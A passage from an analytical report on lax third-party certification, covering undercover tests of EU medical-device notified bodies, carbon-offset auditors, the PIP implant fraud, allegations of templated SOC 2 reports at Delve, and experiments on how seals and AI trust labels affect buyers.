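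These results don't allow a clean before-and-after comparison, because GAO submitted invented products and the later tests measured real ones. But the petrol-powered clock would now need a laboratory result, and the EPA publishes test failures every year. The label still exists to sell efficient products, so a scheme can become much stricter while keeping a promotional purpose. Coglianese and Nash's account of political risk fits the timing, since Congress had tied tax credits, rebates and federal purchasing to the label, which made a worthless approval a scandal about public money.

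The label's success can also lead to a tougher written standard. Under a 2009 agreement, the two agencies may review the requirements for home appliances once labelled models reach about 35% of the market. A label that most products can carry no longer helps buyers choose, but a body that measured success only by the number of labels would have little reason to tighten the standard.

### A fake hip implant

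In the European Union, a manufacturer of a high-risk medical device must get it certified by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to certify devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. In 2012, reporters from the *Daily Telegraph* and the medical journal *BMJ* posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer with a hip implant to sell. They had modelled the invented implant on a metal hip withdrawn worldwide in 2010, and they stated in their dossier that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body.

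The journal's editor, Godlee (2012), writes in *Undercover action* that they approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies. Only one, the Slovak firm EVPÚ, received the full dossier. The others heard about the device and gave quotations or advice.

The sales talk was mostly about speed, price and the chance of success. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), a copy of the journal's press release, puts the price of a certificate between €2,750 and €50,000. A Hungarian body told the reporters that clients rarely "if ever" failed, and an employee of a Turkish one called certification a "money making business". Two Turkish bodies offered to loosen their requirements to save time, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. In South Korea the reporters met a firm that described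 itself as the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) quotes one of its employees as saying "We only focus on how to help our clients".

A representative of the Czech body, ITC, drew the most attention by saying that ITC was on the side of the manufacturer and its products, "not on the side of the patients". ITC replied that the reporters had edited the video and that it had complied with the law.

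EVPÚ's actions matter more than what anyone said to a prospective customer. *UK daily investigates Slovak licensing body* (Cuprik, 2012) describes both. EVPÚ quoted €2,750 and took half in advance. In its written comments, it asked for some missing sections and for manufacturing documents, but marked the pages on the product's features "OK", although the dossier reported the toxic metal. One employee said that only four applications had failed in five years. Another said that EVPÚ would "cross the line" and tell applicants what to fix, which the rules forbid. According to the *Telegraph*, part of the fee depended on the implant passing.

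EVPÚ answered that it had not finished its assessment and had issued nothing. It said it could not have recognised the recalled hip because it had no right to search the European database of dangerous devices. The Slovak regulator inspected the firm and backed it. Hungary's regulator also cleared the bodies it oversees. *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*, from Hungary's Ministry of Human Resources, says that these bodies had known the risks of such a device and had made no offer. The Swiss-based certifier SGS, whose Budapest office the reporters had visited, maintained that its technical review would have caught the problem.

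These replies are partly persuasive. No notified body issued a certificate, so the reporters did not find any false passes and could not estimate their rate. The 14 bodies were not a random sample, and sales staff may promise things that an assessor would refuse. But even without EVPÚ's manufacturing papers, the reporters showed that an assessor could read about toxic metal and raise no objection to the design. According to Mesh Medical Device News Desk, only four of the 14 bodies raised concerns about the implant, so a manufacturer free to choose could avoid those four.

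*Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article*, a statement by the association of notified bodies, says that the system had met its objectives but that members needed to improve how they applied it. It adds that a voluntary code of conduct would now bind all members.

Payment by applicants and competition explain most of what the reporters heard. A promotional purpose may have had some influence on the rules, because European approval exists to open a single market to manufacturers as well as to protect patients. The EU was already revising its device law at the time. Building Better Healthcare's *Undercover probe reveals continuing failures in medical device regulations* quotes the European Commission's response that the new framework was meant to strengthen patient safety and also to allow "rapid and cost-efficient market access". Nothing in the investigation shows that the aim of faster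 market access made any assessor less careful.

### Auditors of carbon credits

A company can claim to have offset its emissions by paying for a reduction elsewhere, such as by protecting a forest that would otherwise have been cleared. The project's developer hires an auditor to confirm the reduction. A registry then issues one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, and the developer sells the credits. Verra, the largest registry, writes the rules and approves the auditors, so it is the scheme owner. Its fee income rises with the number of credits it issues.

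In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue that auditors whom developers choose and pay cannot guarantee that credits are real. For a longer report behind the article, they collected 95 Verra projects that the registry or earlier research had already identified as seriously overstated. The projects protected forests, changed how farmers grew rice, or distributed cleaner cooking stoves. Giles and Coglianese found 305 audits of these projects. Of the 33 auditors on Verra's approved list in December 2024, 21 (64%) had taken part in at least one.

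The 64% is the share of all approved auditors who audited at least one of the 95 projects. It doesn't measure how often auditors get things wrong, because Giles and Coglianese picked only projects whose flaws had got past an auditor. Mongabay, an environmental news site, first reported that two-thirds of the auditors who worked on the projects had failed to spot the flaws, and later corrected the story.

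It is also a low bar. An auditor that makes a serious mistake in only 3% of its audits has a 95% chance of making at least one in 100 audits. A busy and fairly careful firm would probably appear on a list like this.

The authors make a narrower claim for the figure. In replies reprinted in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, they say that their sample was never meant to be representative. They wanted to know whether one or two rogue auditors were behind the scandals, and found that this was not the case. They believe the cause is a structural fault in the way developers hire auditors. Their finding fits that explanation, but without a comparison group of auditors whom developers did not choose or pay, it fits others equally well. Their case for the structural fault rests mainly on experiments and studies from other industries, including auditing experiments like those of Moore and colleagues.

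Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objects that Giles and Coglianese hand-picked less than 4% of its projects, and that four auditors were responsible for most of the flawed validations. If so, the problem was more concentrated than the 64% figure suggests, though 21 auditors could still each have approved at least one bad project. The 4% is not a reliable failure rate either, because it counts only projects that somebody investigated and found flawed, and most of Verra's other projects have not had the same scrutiny.

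Verra also gives a different cause for each group of projects. It attributes the overstated cooking-stove credits to alleged fraud by the developer's former chief executive, who faces criminal charges. It suspended four auditors over 37 rice projects, and it has replaced the old method of calculating forest credits. Giles and Coglianese reply that the cause does not matter, since auditors signed off in every case. That is a fair answer to anyone who advertises audits as a guarantee, but it is weaker as an explanation of what makes auditors lax, because a clever fraud can deceive an honest auditor.

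The forest projects again raise the question of what standard auditors should be judged against. Verra and the auditors' trade association both say that an auditor's job is to check whether a project followed the registry's method. If the method allowed a developer to assume that loggers would have cleared a whole forest, an auditor who approved the resulting credits may have applied a lax standard correctly. Giles disputes that the role is so narrow. In an interview for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, she said that Verra had itself criticised auditors for missing things outside the method. She told Mongabay that she had counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit. An auditor with that much discretion has many chances to favour the client.

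The best estimates of how far credits fall short are independent of her sample. Mongabay cites a 2024 study in *Nature Communications* by Probst and colleagues, which covered 2,346 projects and a fifth of all credits issued. They estimated that more than 84% of those credits did not represent real reductions. Verra rejects some earlier research with similar findings about forests. Probst and colleagues measured the effect on emissions rather than compliance with the rules, so their figure includes shortfalls caused by weak methods, bad audits and dishonest developers. Probst thinks fixing the audits would leave many flawed methods in place.

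Verra notes that applicants pay for audits in almost every industry and asks, "Who else would?" In the Gujarat experiment, a central fund paid the auditors and a lottery assigned them. Renoster, a carbon-ratings firm, proposed a similar system for Verra in 2024, with bonuses for auditors who found overstated credits. Verra declined, replying that auditors from outside a region could double the cost of an audit. This is a real objection for a small project in a remote forest, though limiting the lottery to auditors from the region would address much of it. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) also calls for random assignment, and for registries to disclose failed audits.

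Verra says that its own staff review every audit before it issues credits and often deny or reduce them. The 95 projects passed that review too. The review is relevant to the promotional purpose because Verra, like the auditors, had a stake in issuing more credits. Buyers also wanted many credits at a low price, as Coglianese pointed out in the interview. A company that buys a worthless credit can still report the offset and may never suffer for it, unlike the buyer of an inefficient Energy Star refrigerator, who eventually gets the electricity bill. But Verra also earned a fee on each credit, so this case cannot separate the effect of its interest in spreading offsets from the effect of payment.

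Lax certification has not clearly helped the voluntary carbon market grow in the long run. The market's value fell from about $2 billion in 2021 to about $500 million in 2024, according to the interviewer's figures, and Giles and Coglianese blame alarm over exaggerated credits for stalling it.

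## Failures examined after the fact: breast implants and software security reports

An inquiry after a failure can show how a particular false pass happened, but not how common false passes are. A certifier that is careless with 1% of its certificates and one that is careless with 20% could each produce a single scandal, and the two inquiry reports might be very similar.

A French manufacturer deceived the certifier of its breast implants for years, and an anonymous customer has accused an American start-up of arranging security audits that never took place. In both cases the companies paid for their own assessments, either directly or as part of a package. The evidence therefore mostly concerns payment by applicants and pressure for speed. A promotional purpose appears mainly in the European Union's later decisions about how quickly to enforce stricter rules.

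### Industrial silicone in approved implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants to an estimated 300,000 women worldwide. In 2010 French inspectors found that it had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. The company collapsed, and in 2013 a court in Marseille sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

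PIP had appointed the German notified body TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, as Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) explains. TÜV approved PIP's procedures for making implants and a design dossier that specified the medical-grade gel. Neither approval required anyone to analyse the contents of an implant from the production line. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV visited the factory eight times, always by appointment. It never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested.

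Mas told the police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from TÜV since 1993. PIP knew about visits some ten days ahead, and before the auditors arrived, workers removed the containers of industrial silicone and prepared documents that mentioned only the approved gel. The auditors then compared PIP's paperwork with its procedures, and they matched.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. When Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked what European law had required of TÜV, the European Court of Justice (2017) answered that a notified body such as TÜV had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through a manufacturer's business records. It did have to act on evidence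 that a device might not comply.

Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, point out that the court also confirmed that the notified body's role is to protect the people who receive the device, but left national courts to decide whether those people could claim damages from that body.

National courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. According to The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, while every German court that had decided a PIP case by then had found it not liable. A French appeal court overturned the Toulon judgment in 2015, France's highest court set that decision aside in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. The German federal court dismissed Mrs Schmitt's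 claim in 2017, but in 2020 it accepted in a different PIP case that a notified body could in principle owe damages to patients.

A certifier that expects to compensate victims has more to lose from a false pass. For most of the time that PIP was cheating, no notified body could have known whether it would have to compensate them.

The case is weaker evidence that payment made TÜV lenient. PIP chose and paid TÜV, and a certifier that wants to keep a client has little reason to inspect unannounced. But the law did not generally require TÜV to do more, and PIP's deception could have fooled an auditor with no financial interest in the result.

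### Europe tightens its rules and then postpones them

In September 2013, before a new law was in place, the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years, and more often if the devices were risky. It also told them to test samples and compare the amount of critical raw material a manufacturer had bought with the number of devices it had made. Mrs Schmitt said TÜV should have carried out a similar check.

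The Commission also changed how countries supervised notified bodies. National authorities had previously assessed them alone, but now experts from the Commission and other member states joined the assessments. Some notified bodies lost their designation, had it restricted or gave it up. Their number fell from 78 in 2012, when reporters tried to get a fake hip implant approved, to fewer than 60 in 2017.

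The EU adopted a new regulation on medical devices in 2017. It required stronger clinical evidence from manufacturers, added expert scrutiny of some high-risk implants, and made every notified body apply for designation again. It also made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years, which was less often than the Commission had recommended in 2013.

The regulation was due to apply from May 2020, but the EU postponed it for a year because of the pandemic. When it took effect in May 2021, only about twenty notified bodies had qualified under it. Manufacturers could keep selling many devices under their old certificates until May 2024, but there were too few certifiers to replace those certificates in time. According to the Commission, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022.

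In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024, and its device could not pose an unacceptable risk or change significantly in design. The extension let devices that had passed under the old system stay on sale for several more years without meeting the new standard, though it did not lower that standard.

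In December 2025 the Commission went further and proposed simplifying the regulation itself. Certificates would no longer expire after a fixed period of at most five years, though notified bodies would still review them periodically. Routine surveillance would become lighter. The stated aims included lower costs, a more competitive European industry and a reliable supply of devices.

Manufacturers' associations argue that certification under the regulation is slow, expensive and unpredictable. They say companies have withdrawn older products and launched new ones in the United States first, and that small firms suffer most. Patients have interests on both sides. Women with PIP implants needed someone to inspect the factory, but heart specialists who treat children have warned that manufacturers may give up rarely used devices because recertifying them costs more than they earn. Patient and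 consumer groups have generally accepted less paperwork but opposed weaker requirements for clinical evidence or less oversight.

Slow certification created pressure to relax the rules here. The EU made it harder to become a notified body, so fewer of them were left to carry out longer assessments. The resulting queue became the main argument for delaying the new rules. This can happen even if every certifier is honest. Legislators had to choose between leaving hospitals short of devices and relying longer on certificates from a system they had judged inadequate.

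The EU's decision to relax its timetable is the part of the PIP affair that most resembles the effect of wanting adoption, because the EU collected no fees from applicants and acted to keep products on the market. The comparison is imperfect because the EU was mostly protecting the supply of devices that doctors already used, and a hospital that loses a heart catheter is worse off than one that waits another year for a chatbot. A government that promotes a new technology has a weaker excuse for relaxing its timetable, though it may face the same backlog of applications if it sets high requirements before enough certifiers can meet them.

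### What a SOC 2 report is and why sellers need one

A company that buys online software usually hands its data to the seller and wants to know whether the seller keeps it safe. In the United States, the buyer often asks for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the seller's security controls, such as removing a departing employee's access or testing that backups work. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) owns the scheme, and only licensed accountants may sign the reports.

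The accountant always examines security and may also examine availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether the system processes data correctly. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often three months or more for a first report. The seller describes its system and promises that the description is accurate. The accountant then designs tests, examines the evidence, reports the result for each control and gives an overall opinion.

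Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, says in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a SOC 2 report is not a certification, because two reports can cover quite different things. She also says it offers the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. Many buyers still treat it as a certificate, and like a certificate, it is a third party's written statement about a company's controls that the company pays for.

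A start-up without a SOC 2 security report may lose a large customer before the customer has looked at the product. In June 2026, the compliance company Scytale used this fear in advertisements on billboards and an LED truck during New York's Tech Week. According to *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals* (Constantin, 2026), the message was that your prospect has just asked for SOC 2 and you don't have it.

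Scytale is one of dozens of companies selling software that helps firms prepare for a SOC 2 audit. The software can pull evidence directly from a client's systems, so the auditor has fewer screenshots to read. But Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, also describes vendors that promise compliance within weeks or even hours. These vendors cannot sign the reports themselves, so some send clients to a network of small accounting firms, sometimes with overseas operations.

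Under this arrangement, an auditor that reports bad news may lose hundreds of clients instead of one, because a single vendor sends it most of its work. In April the AICPA warned its members about relying heavily on referrals from one vendor, and about vendors that set deadlines or the audit fee. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* adds that advertising a "100% pass rate" may break the profession's code, even when the vendor does the advertising.

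### The allegations against Delve

Delve, which two MIT students founded in 2023, was one of the companies selling fast compliance. It said its AI could make a company compliant in days instead of months. By July 2025 it had raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million, and it later claimed more than 1,700 customers. After the scandal broke, Delve still promised on its website that customers would "close deals quicker".

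In March 2026 someone using the name DeepDelver, who claimed to work for a former customer of Delve, accused the company of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company supplied customers with invented evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and sent the reports to firms that signed them without checking. According to the post, nearly all of Delve's customers had gone through two such firms in the previous six months.

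DeepDelver recounts a sales call in which Delve said compliance would take ten hours of work instead of hundreds. Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 once the customer mentioned a competitor, and added a second certificate and a 200-hour security test. When the customer raised worries about the audit, Delve allegedly replied that it had never failed one. The platform then offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had not taken place, along with a list of ten standard risks. Getting through the platform took about four hours, plus two for each employee, and doing the work properly afterwards took more than 200 hours.

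The broader allegations rest on a spreadsheet that was exposed online in December 2025 and linked to hundreds of reports. DeepDelver searched the text of these reports and separately compared the security pages that Delve hosted for its customers. The table gives the main counts and, in the last column, an assessment of whether a shared template could innocently explain them.

| What DeepDelver counted | Result | Could a shared template explain it innocently? |
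|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 reports, mostly drafts, with the same sentence about security software | 493 of 494 | Partly, if customers were meant to correct it |
| SOC 2 reports with the same grammatical mistake | 492 of 494 | Yes |
| Type II reports with the same test results for four controls | 259 of 259 | Only if auditors replaced the results before signing |
| Public security pages listing the same 51 controls | 321 of 322 | Yes for the list, but it doesn't show that each customer had all 51 |

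The 99.8% figure is the share of reports (493 of 494) that contained one particular sentence, not a measure of how much of their text matched. Some accounts have misreported it. Analytics Drift, for example, said that 493 of 494 reports were 99.8% identical. DeepDelver does allege that the reports were almost entirely the same apart from a short company description, two diagrams and a signature.

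The test results are harder to explain than the shared sentence. All 259 Type II reports stated that no security incident, customer departure or important staff change had occurred, so the auditor could not test the related controls. If each company had only a 5% chance of losing a customer during the audit period, and these chances were independent, the probability that none of the 259 lost one would be 0.95^259, or about one in 590,000. The drafts therefore almost certainly contained standard wording that nobody had yet checked against the facts.

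The main dispute is whether anyone checked it later. DeepDelver found auditors' conclusions in drafts for customers that had not yet described their systems, and even in test files where someone had typed random letters as the company's name. One draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and another's licence number under the opinion. DeepDelver also compared drafts with final reports for a few customers and found that the only change to the text was the auditor's digital signature. If that held for the rest, the accountants signed conclusions that Delve had written. But the published comparison covers only those few final reports, which do not show what an auditor examined before signing.

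DeepDelver, the anonymous source, also has a stake in the story as an unhappy customer, and treats Delve's guilt as settled. The author admits that their own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet when Delve's software gave a buyer false answers. These damaging admissions make the account more believable in one respect, since DeepDelver had little reason to invent them. They also show that the company cared more about getting the report than about having the controls.

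### Delve's denial and partial retreat

Delve denied faking anything. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that Delve organises evidence and gives customers a draft to edit, after which licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final report. It says customers can choose any auditor, including one from Delve's network. Delve called the board minutes and policies starting points that customers were responsible for correcting, and said similar wording was to be expected when companies follow the same standard.

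This is a reasonable defence of the shared list of controls, since many small software companies face the same risks and a competent adviser would recommend much the same measures to all of them. It is a poor defence of identical results, because a standard sets out what to examine without determining the findings. Delve responds that the reports were drafts. The auditors' working papers could settle the matter, because they should record who tested what and when.

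Delve soon offered its customers a free second audit and a free security test. Its chief executive, Kaushik, wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve would remove audit firms that didn't meet its standards and halt any automation that touched the audit process. He did not admit to fraud, but the plan to remove audit firms suggests that some may not have been working properly.

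Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen the spreadsheet and used it in a smear campaign. In an earlier email to customers, which DeepDelver reproduced, he had blamed human error for making the spreadsheet public. Both accounts could be true if someone with bad intentions found a file that Delve had left open. How the spreadsheet got out has little bearing on whether the auditors did their work, and Kaushik's email confirmed that the spreadsheet linked to draft audit reports.

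### What investors, customers and accountants did

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that one of the founders described this as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers announced moves to rival platforms. These are signs of lost confidence but do not establish what happened, since an investor or customer may leave just to avoid being associated with Delve.

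According to Analytics Drift, no regulator had taken formal action over the allegations against Delve and its auditors by 4 April 2026, so there was no official finding on whether they were true.

Accountants were already worried before DeepDelver's post appeared. In the February article, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman complained about firms that produce template reports. "You can compare any five of their reports", he said, and find only the logo changed. He did not name Delve. Schellman competes with cheap auditors, so it benefits if customers distrust them, but his description closely matches DeepDelver's and came first. Pawlicki said in April that most companies hire credible auditors and do the job properly. Neither O'Brien nor Pawlicki gave figures, so it isn't known how common copied reports are.

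The AICPA checks its members mainly through peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm examine a selection of its work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes guidance issued in May, which also does not mention Delve. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, reviewers may compare the reports from about five of its SOC 2 audits, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Audits not designed around each client's own risks count as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its procedures or have an outsider review its finished work. From June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early and help them choose which audits to examine.

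Comparing reports matters because reviewers can't detect copying from a single file. If a firm copies 60% of its reports from one template, a random selection of five will include at least two copies 91% of the time. If it copies 30%, the chance falls to 47%. The method should therefore catch a firm that copies nearly all its reports, as DeepDelver alleges, but it could easily miss one that copies only those for its smallest clients. It also works only if the firm is enrolled in peer review. Pawlicki noted that licensed accountants who sign fraudulent reports without being enrolled are breaking state law, but peer reviewers won't find them.

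### Procedures without the product, and reports without the procedures

TÜV's auditors visited PIP's factory and examined its procedures but missed what was going into the implants. If DeepDelver is right, Delve's auditors did not even examine procedures. These failures call for different remedies. A wider duty to inspect would have made PIP's fraud much harder, because an unannounced visit might have uncovered the industrial silicone and a laboratory could have identified it. It would do little to stop auditors who sign whatever they receive. The AICPA's standards already require accountants to gather evidence and reach their own conclusions, and a dishonest firm could still copy its reports under a more demanding SOC 2 standard. Someone has to check the auditors' work, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

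PIP hid its silicone from the certifier, so both the certifier and the patients were victims of the fraud. In the Delve case, by DeepDelver's account, almost everyone got what they wanted in the short run. The software company got its report, the auditor got its fee, and Delve kept a customer. The report was meant to protect buyers, but when selling to large companies, DeepDelver found that some of them "just tick some internal box and move on". Others asked for the security test and risk assessment behind the report, and DeepDelver's employer lost several deals because it could not produce them.

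Jeff Brown, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), similarly thinks the hundreds of companies that accepted pre-filled evidence without question show how far the market has put speed ahead of working controls. If he is right, Delve's promise of speed responded to demand as much as it caused laxity. The auditors, like New York's emissions-testing garages, could then have gained customers from a reputation for leniency.

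In both cases the most useful evidence was something the assessed company had not prepared for its auditor. PIP could tidy its factory before a visit, but it could not easily make its purchases of medical-grade gel match the number of implants it sold. A copied SOC 2 report can look convincing until someone compares it with another client's. A certifier of AI companies, including one whose certificate is modelled on SOC 2, could make similar comparisons. It could check a company's written testing policy against the dated logs of its tests, or its incident register against complaints from its users.

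## Experiments on how buyers respond to seals and AI labels

The argument that certification speeds AI adoption depends on buyers being more willing to use certified products and caring how strict the certifier was. If buyers didn't care about strictness, a scheme would lose nothing by being lax. Researchers have often used seals in online shops and labels on AI to test whether certification makes buyers more willing to use a product, but they have hardly tested whether buyers care about strictness. None of these experiments observes certifiers at work, so they cannot show that applicants' fees or a promotional purpose makes certifiers lax, but they help to show how much business a lax certifier would risk.

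### Seals in online shops

The best evidence that seals increase sales comes from a field experiment that Özpolat, Gao and colleagues (2013) analysed in *The value of third-party assurance seals in online retailing*. A large seal provider showed its seal in a random selection of 9,098 shopping sessions on one retailer's website, and shoppers were more likely to complete a purchase when the seal appeared. Because the seal was shown at random on a single site, differences between shops or shoppers cannot easily explain the result. The provider had an interest in a positive finding, but the random design limits how far that could have distorted it.

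The same provider, or one like it, later shared data from experiments at 493 retailers, covering more than 250,000 transactions. Özpolat and Jank (2015) found in *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals* that seals had the most effect for small shops and new shoppers, partly making up for the shop's obscurity and the shopper's inexperience. Seals also worked better for expensive baskets, though only in the later stages of a purchase. Showing more than two seals could make shoppers less likely to buy.

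These results support the first premise, at least for online shopping. They don't test the second, because the experiments varied whether shoppers saw a seal, not how carefully anyone had checked the shop. An extra sale would have counted the same whether the shopper knew what the provider checked or just found the badge reassuring. The shoppers who responded most were also new, so they had little experience for judging whether a seal was deserved.

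*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) proposes a way to test the second premise. It calls a sign of trustworthiness "warranted" only if it reflects the quality it signals and brings people's trust into line with that quality. Researchers can check this by changing the real quality and measuring whether trust changes with it. A seal that raised trust in good and bad shops equally would fail this test, although it would look like a success in an experiment measuring only sales. It would also fail Edelman's condition for an informative seal if bad shops could get it as easily as good ones.

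### What makes shoppers sceptical

*Why so skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment on scepticism towards seals, with 757 participants. According to the paper, most earlier research used famous seals and presented them favourably. Participants became sceptical if they thought a seal did not match the company's real quality, or that its issuer was dishonest, incompetent or biased. Sceptical participants trusted the company less and felt less protected by it, partly because they inferred that the company was using the seal to manipulate them.

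This experiment is the closest thing to evidence that buyers punish lax certifiers. Since mistrust of the issuer spreads to the companies that display its seal, a good company would have reason to leave a discredited certifier. However, the experiment concerns what people believe about a seal, and a lax certifier suffers only if buyers find out that it is lax. Many consumers know very little about what seals mean. Lins and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than half of consumers wrongly assumed that the issuer approved of a company's business practices. Some companies also display seals that nobody has awarded them.

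A British survey suggests that such fakes can work. Amtivo, a certification company, mixed three invented trust marks, including one from a non-existent Residential Electrical Safety Authority, with ten established ones. One in three people fell for the fakes. Amtivo benefits if the public worries about bogus marks, and believing a logo in a survey is different from hiring an electrician because of it. But people who mistake an invented mark for a real one are unlikely to notice when one genuine certifier spends half as long on its checks as another.

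### Labels on AI

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland who matched the population in age and gender. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. They then read about a certification label and rated the same AI again, assuming it had the label.

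| Use of AI | Rating | Without the label | With the label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Trust | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| High-stakes | Willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Low-stakes | Trust | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Low-stakes | Willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

The increases are small to medium, and even with the label, people trusted high-stakes AI less than they trusted low-stakes AI without it. The true effect may be smaller still, because the study had no control group that rated the AI twice without hearing about a label. Between the two ratings, participants also answered whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 71% said yes. Some may have raised their second rating to be consistent with that answer.

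The label was the Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label, a real label whose 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. "Reliability" here means things like keeping the service running. In twelve interviews before the survey, some people noticed that the label did not cover how often the AI was right, and warned that it could lead to "blind trust". Survey participants nevertheless became more willing to use AI for medical diagnosis, hiring and loans. Better data protection is a sensible reason to be more willing, but a patient also needs to know whether the diagnosis is correct.

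The interviewees wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the organisations they audited, so they did care, when asked, about applicants paying their auditors. They also complained that food shoppers already face some twenty organic labels and can hardly tell them apart. The survey did not include a weaker label, so it could not show whether people would have trusted one less. It found that trust rose, but it did not vary the quality of the AI, so it could not show whether the increase was deserved.

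*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals did not usually affect trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the AI system, but they understood these seals least. People may therefore want rigorous checking without being able to recognise it. A seal from a respected ministry or standards body could then win buyers' trust even if the test behind it was weak.

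*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) discusses the possibility that labels have most effect on systems people already consider moderately trustworthy, which could explain the conflicting results. The Swiss figures fit this, since the label raised ratings more for high-stakes AI, which started near the middle of the scale. But this could also be because ratings that start higher have less room to rise. Research on online shopping has also been inconsistent. One team first found no effect of labels on trust, then found a strong effect years later.

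The wording of a label can change attitudes even when nobody has checked anything. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The wording made no significant difference to how they judged three specific scenarios, but those who had read about "trustworthy" AI expected the technology to be easier to use and saw it as more benevolent. A promotional label could probably create similarly favourable impressions without improving anyone's judgement of what a car should do.

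People respond to differences between labels when the labels display them. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested how 100 people in Germany and Austria responded to fictional smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had no label. Others had a traffic-light label that was red, yellow or green depending on whether the product met seven European criteria for trustworthy AI to a low, intermediate or high degree. Trust, acceptance and intention to use rose from red to yellow to green, and participants were willing to pay more for better-rated products. Advertising slogans made no difference.

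Participants knew the criteria but not the thresholds for each colour, and Pfeuffer had assigned the colours at random. They believed the ratings without knowing how they had been decided. The gap in trust between green and red products was wider among people who knew more about AI, but their knowledge gave them no way to judge whether the label was accurate. A real scheme that gave out green labels too easily might increase trust just as much, at least until something went wrong.

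Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as products with a yellow label. A company expecting a red rating would therefore do better to stay out of a voluntary scheme. A pass/fail certificate has a similar weakness, because buyers cannot tell whether an uncertified product failed or its maker never applied.

### Experiments in which the AI was sometimes bad

People who judge imaginary products can't discover that a label was wrong. In a more recent experiment, 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Some were told that the AI was certified, and the AI was unreliable for some participants. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, an AI vendor's summary of the results, reports that before anyone had used the system, certification raised average trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. After people had used it, the system's reliability was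 the main influence on trust and vigilance, and certification no longer had a direct effect. When a certified AI performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified AI that performed badly, and this lowered their trust.

Certification therefore raised trust whether or not the AI deserved it, and people corrected the mistake after experience with the AI. This is encouraging for rigour where users soon see errors, because a company might avoid a certificate that leads its customers to expect too much. But a hospital may not learn for years that its software missed a tumour, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that the software was wrong. The experiment also does not show whether people blamed the certifier, because it measured trust in the AI.

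In one result more favourable to certification, users of an unreliable AI followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. This is a benefit, but it would also appear if users followed all of the AI's advice more often, including its incorrect advice.

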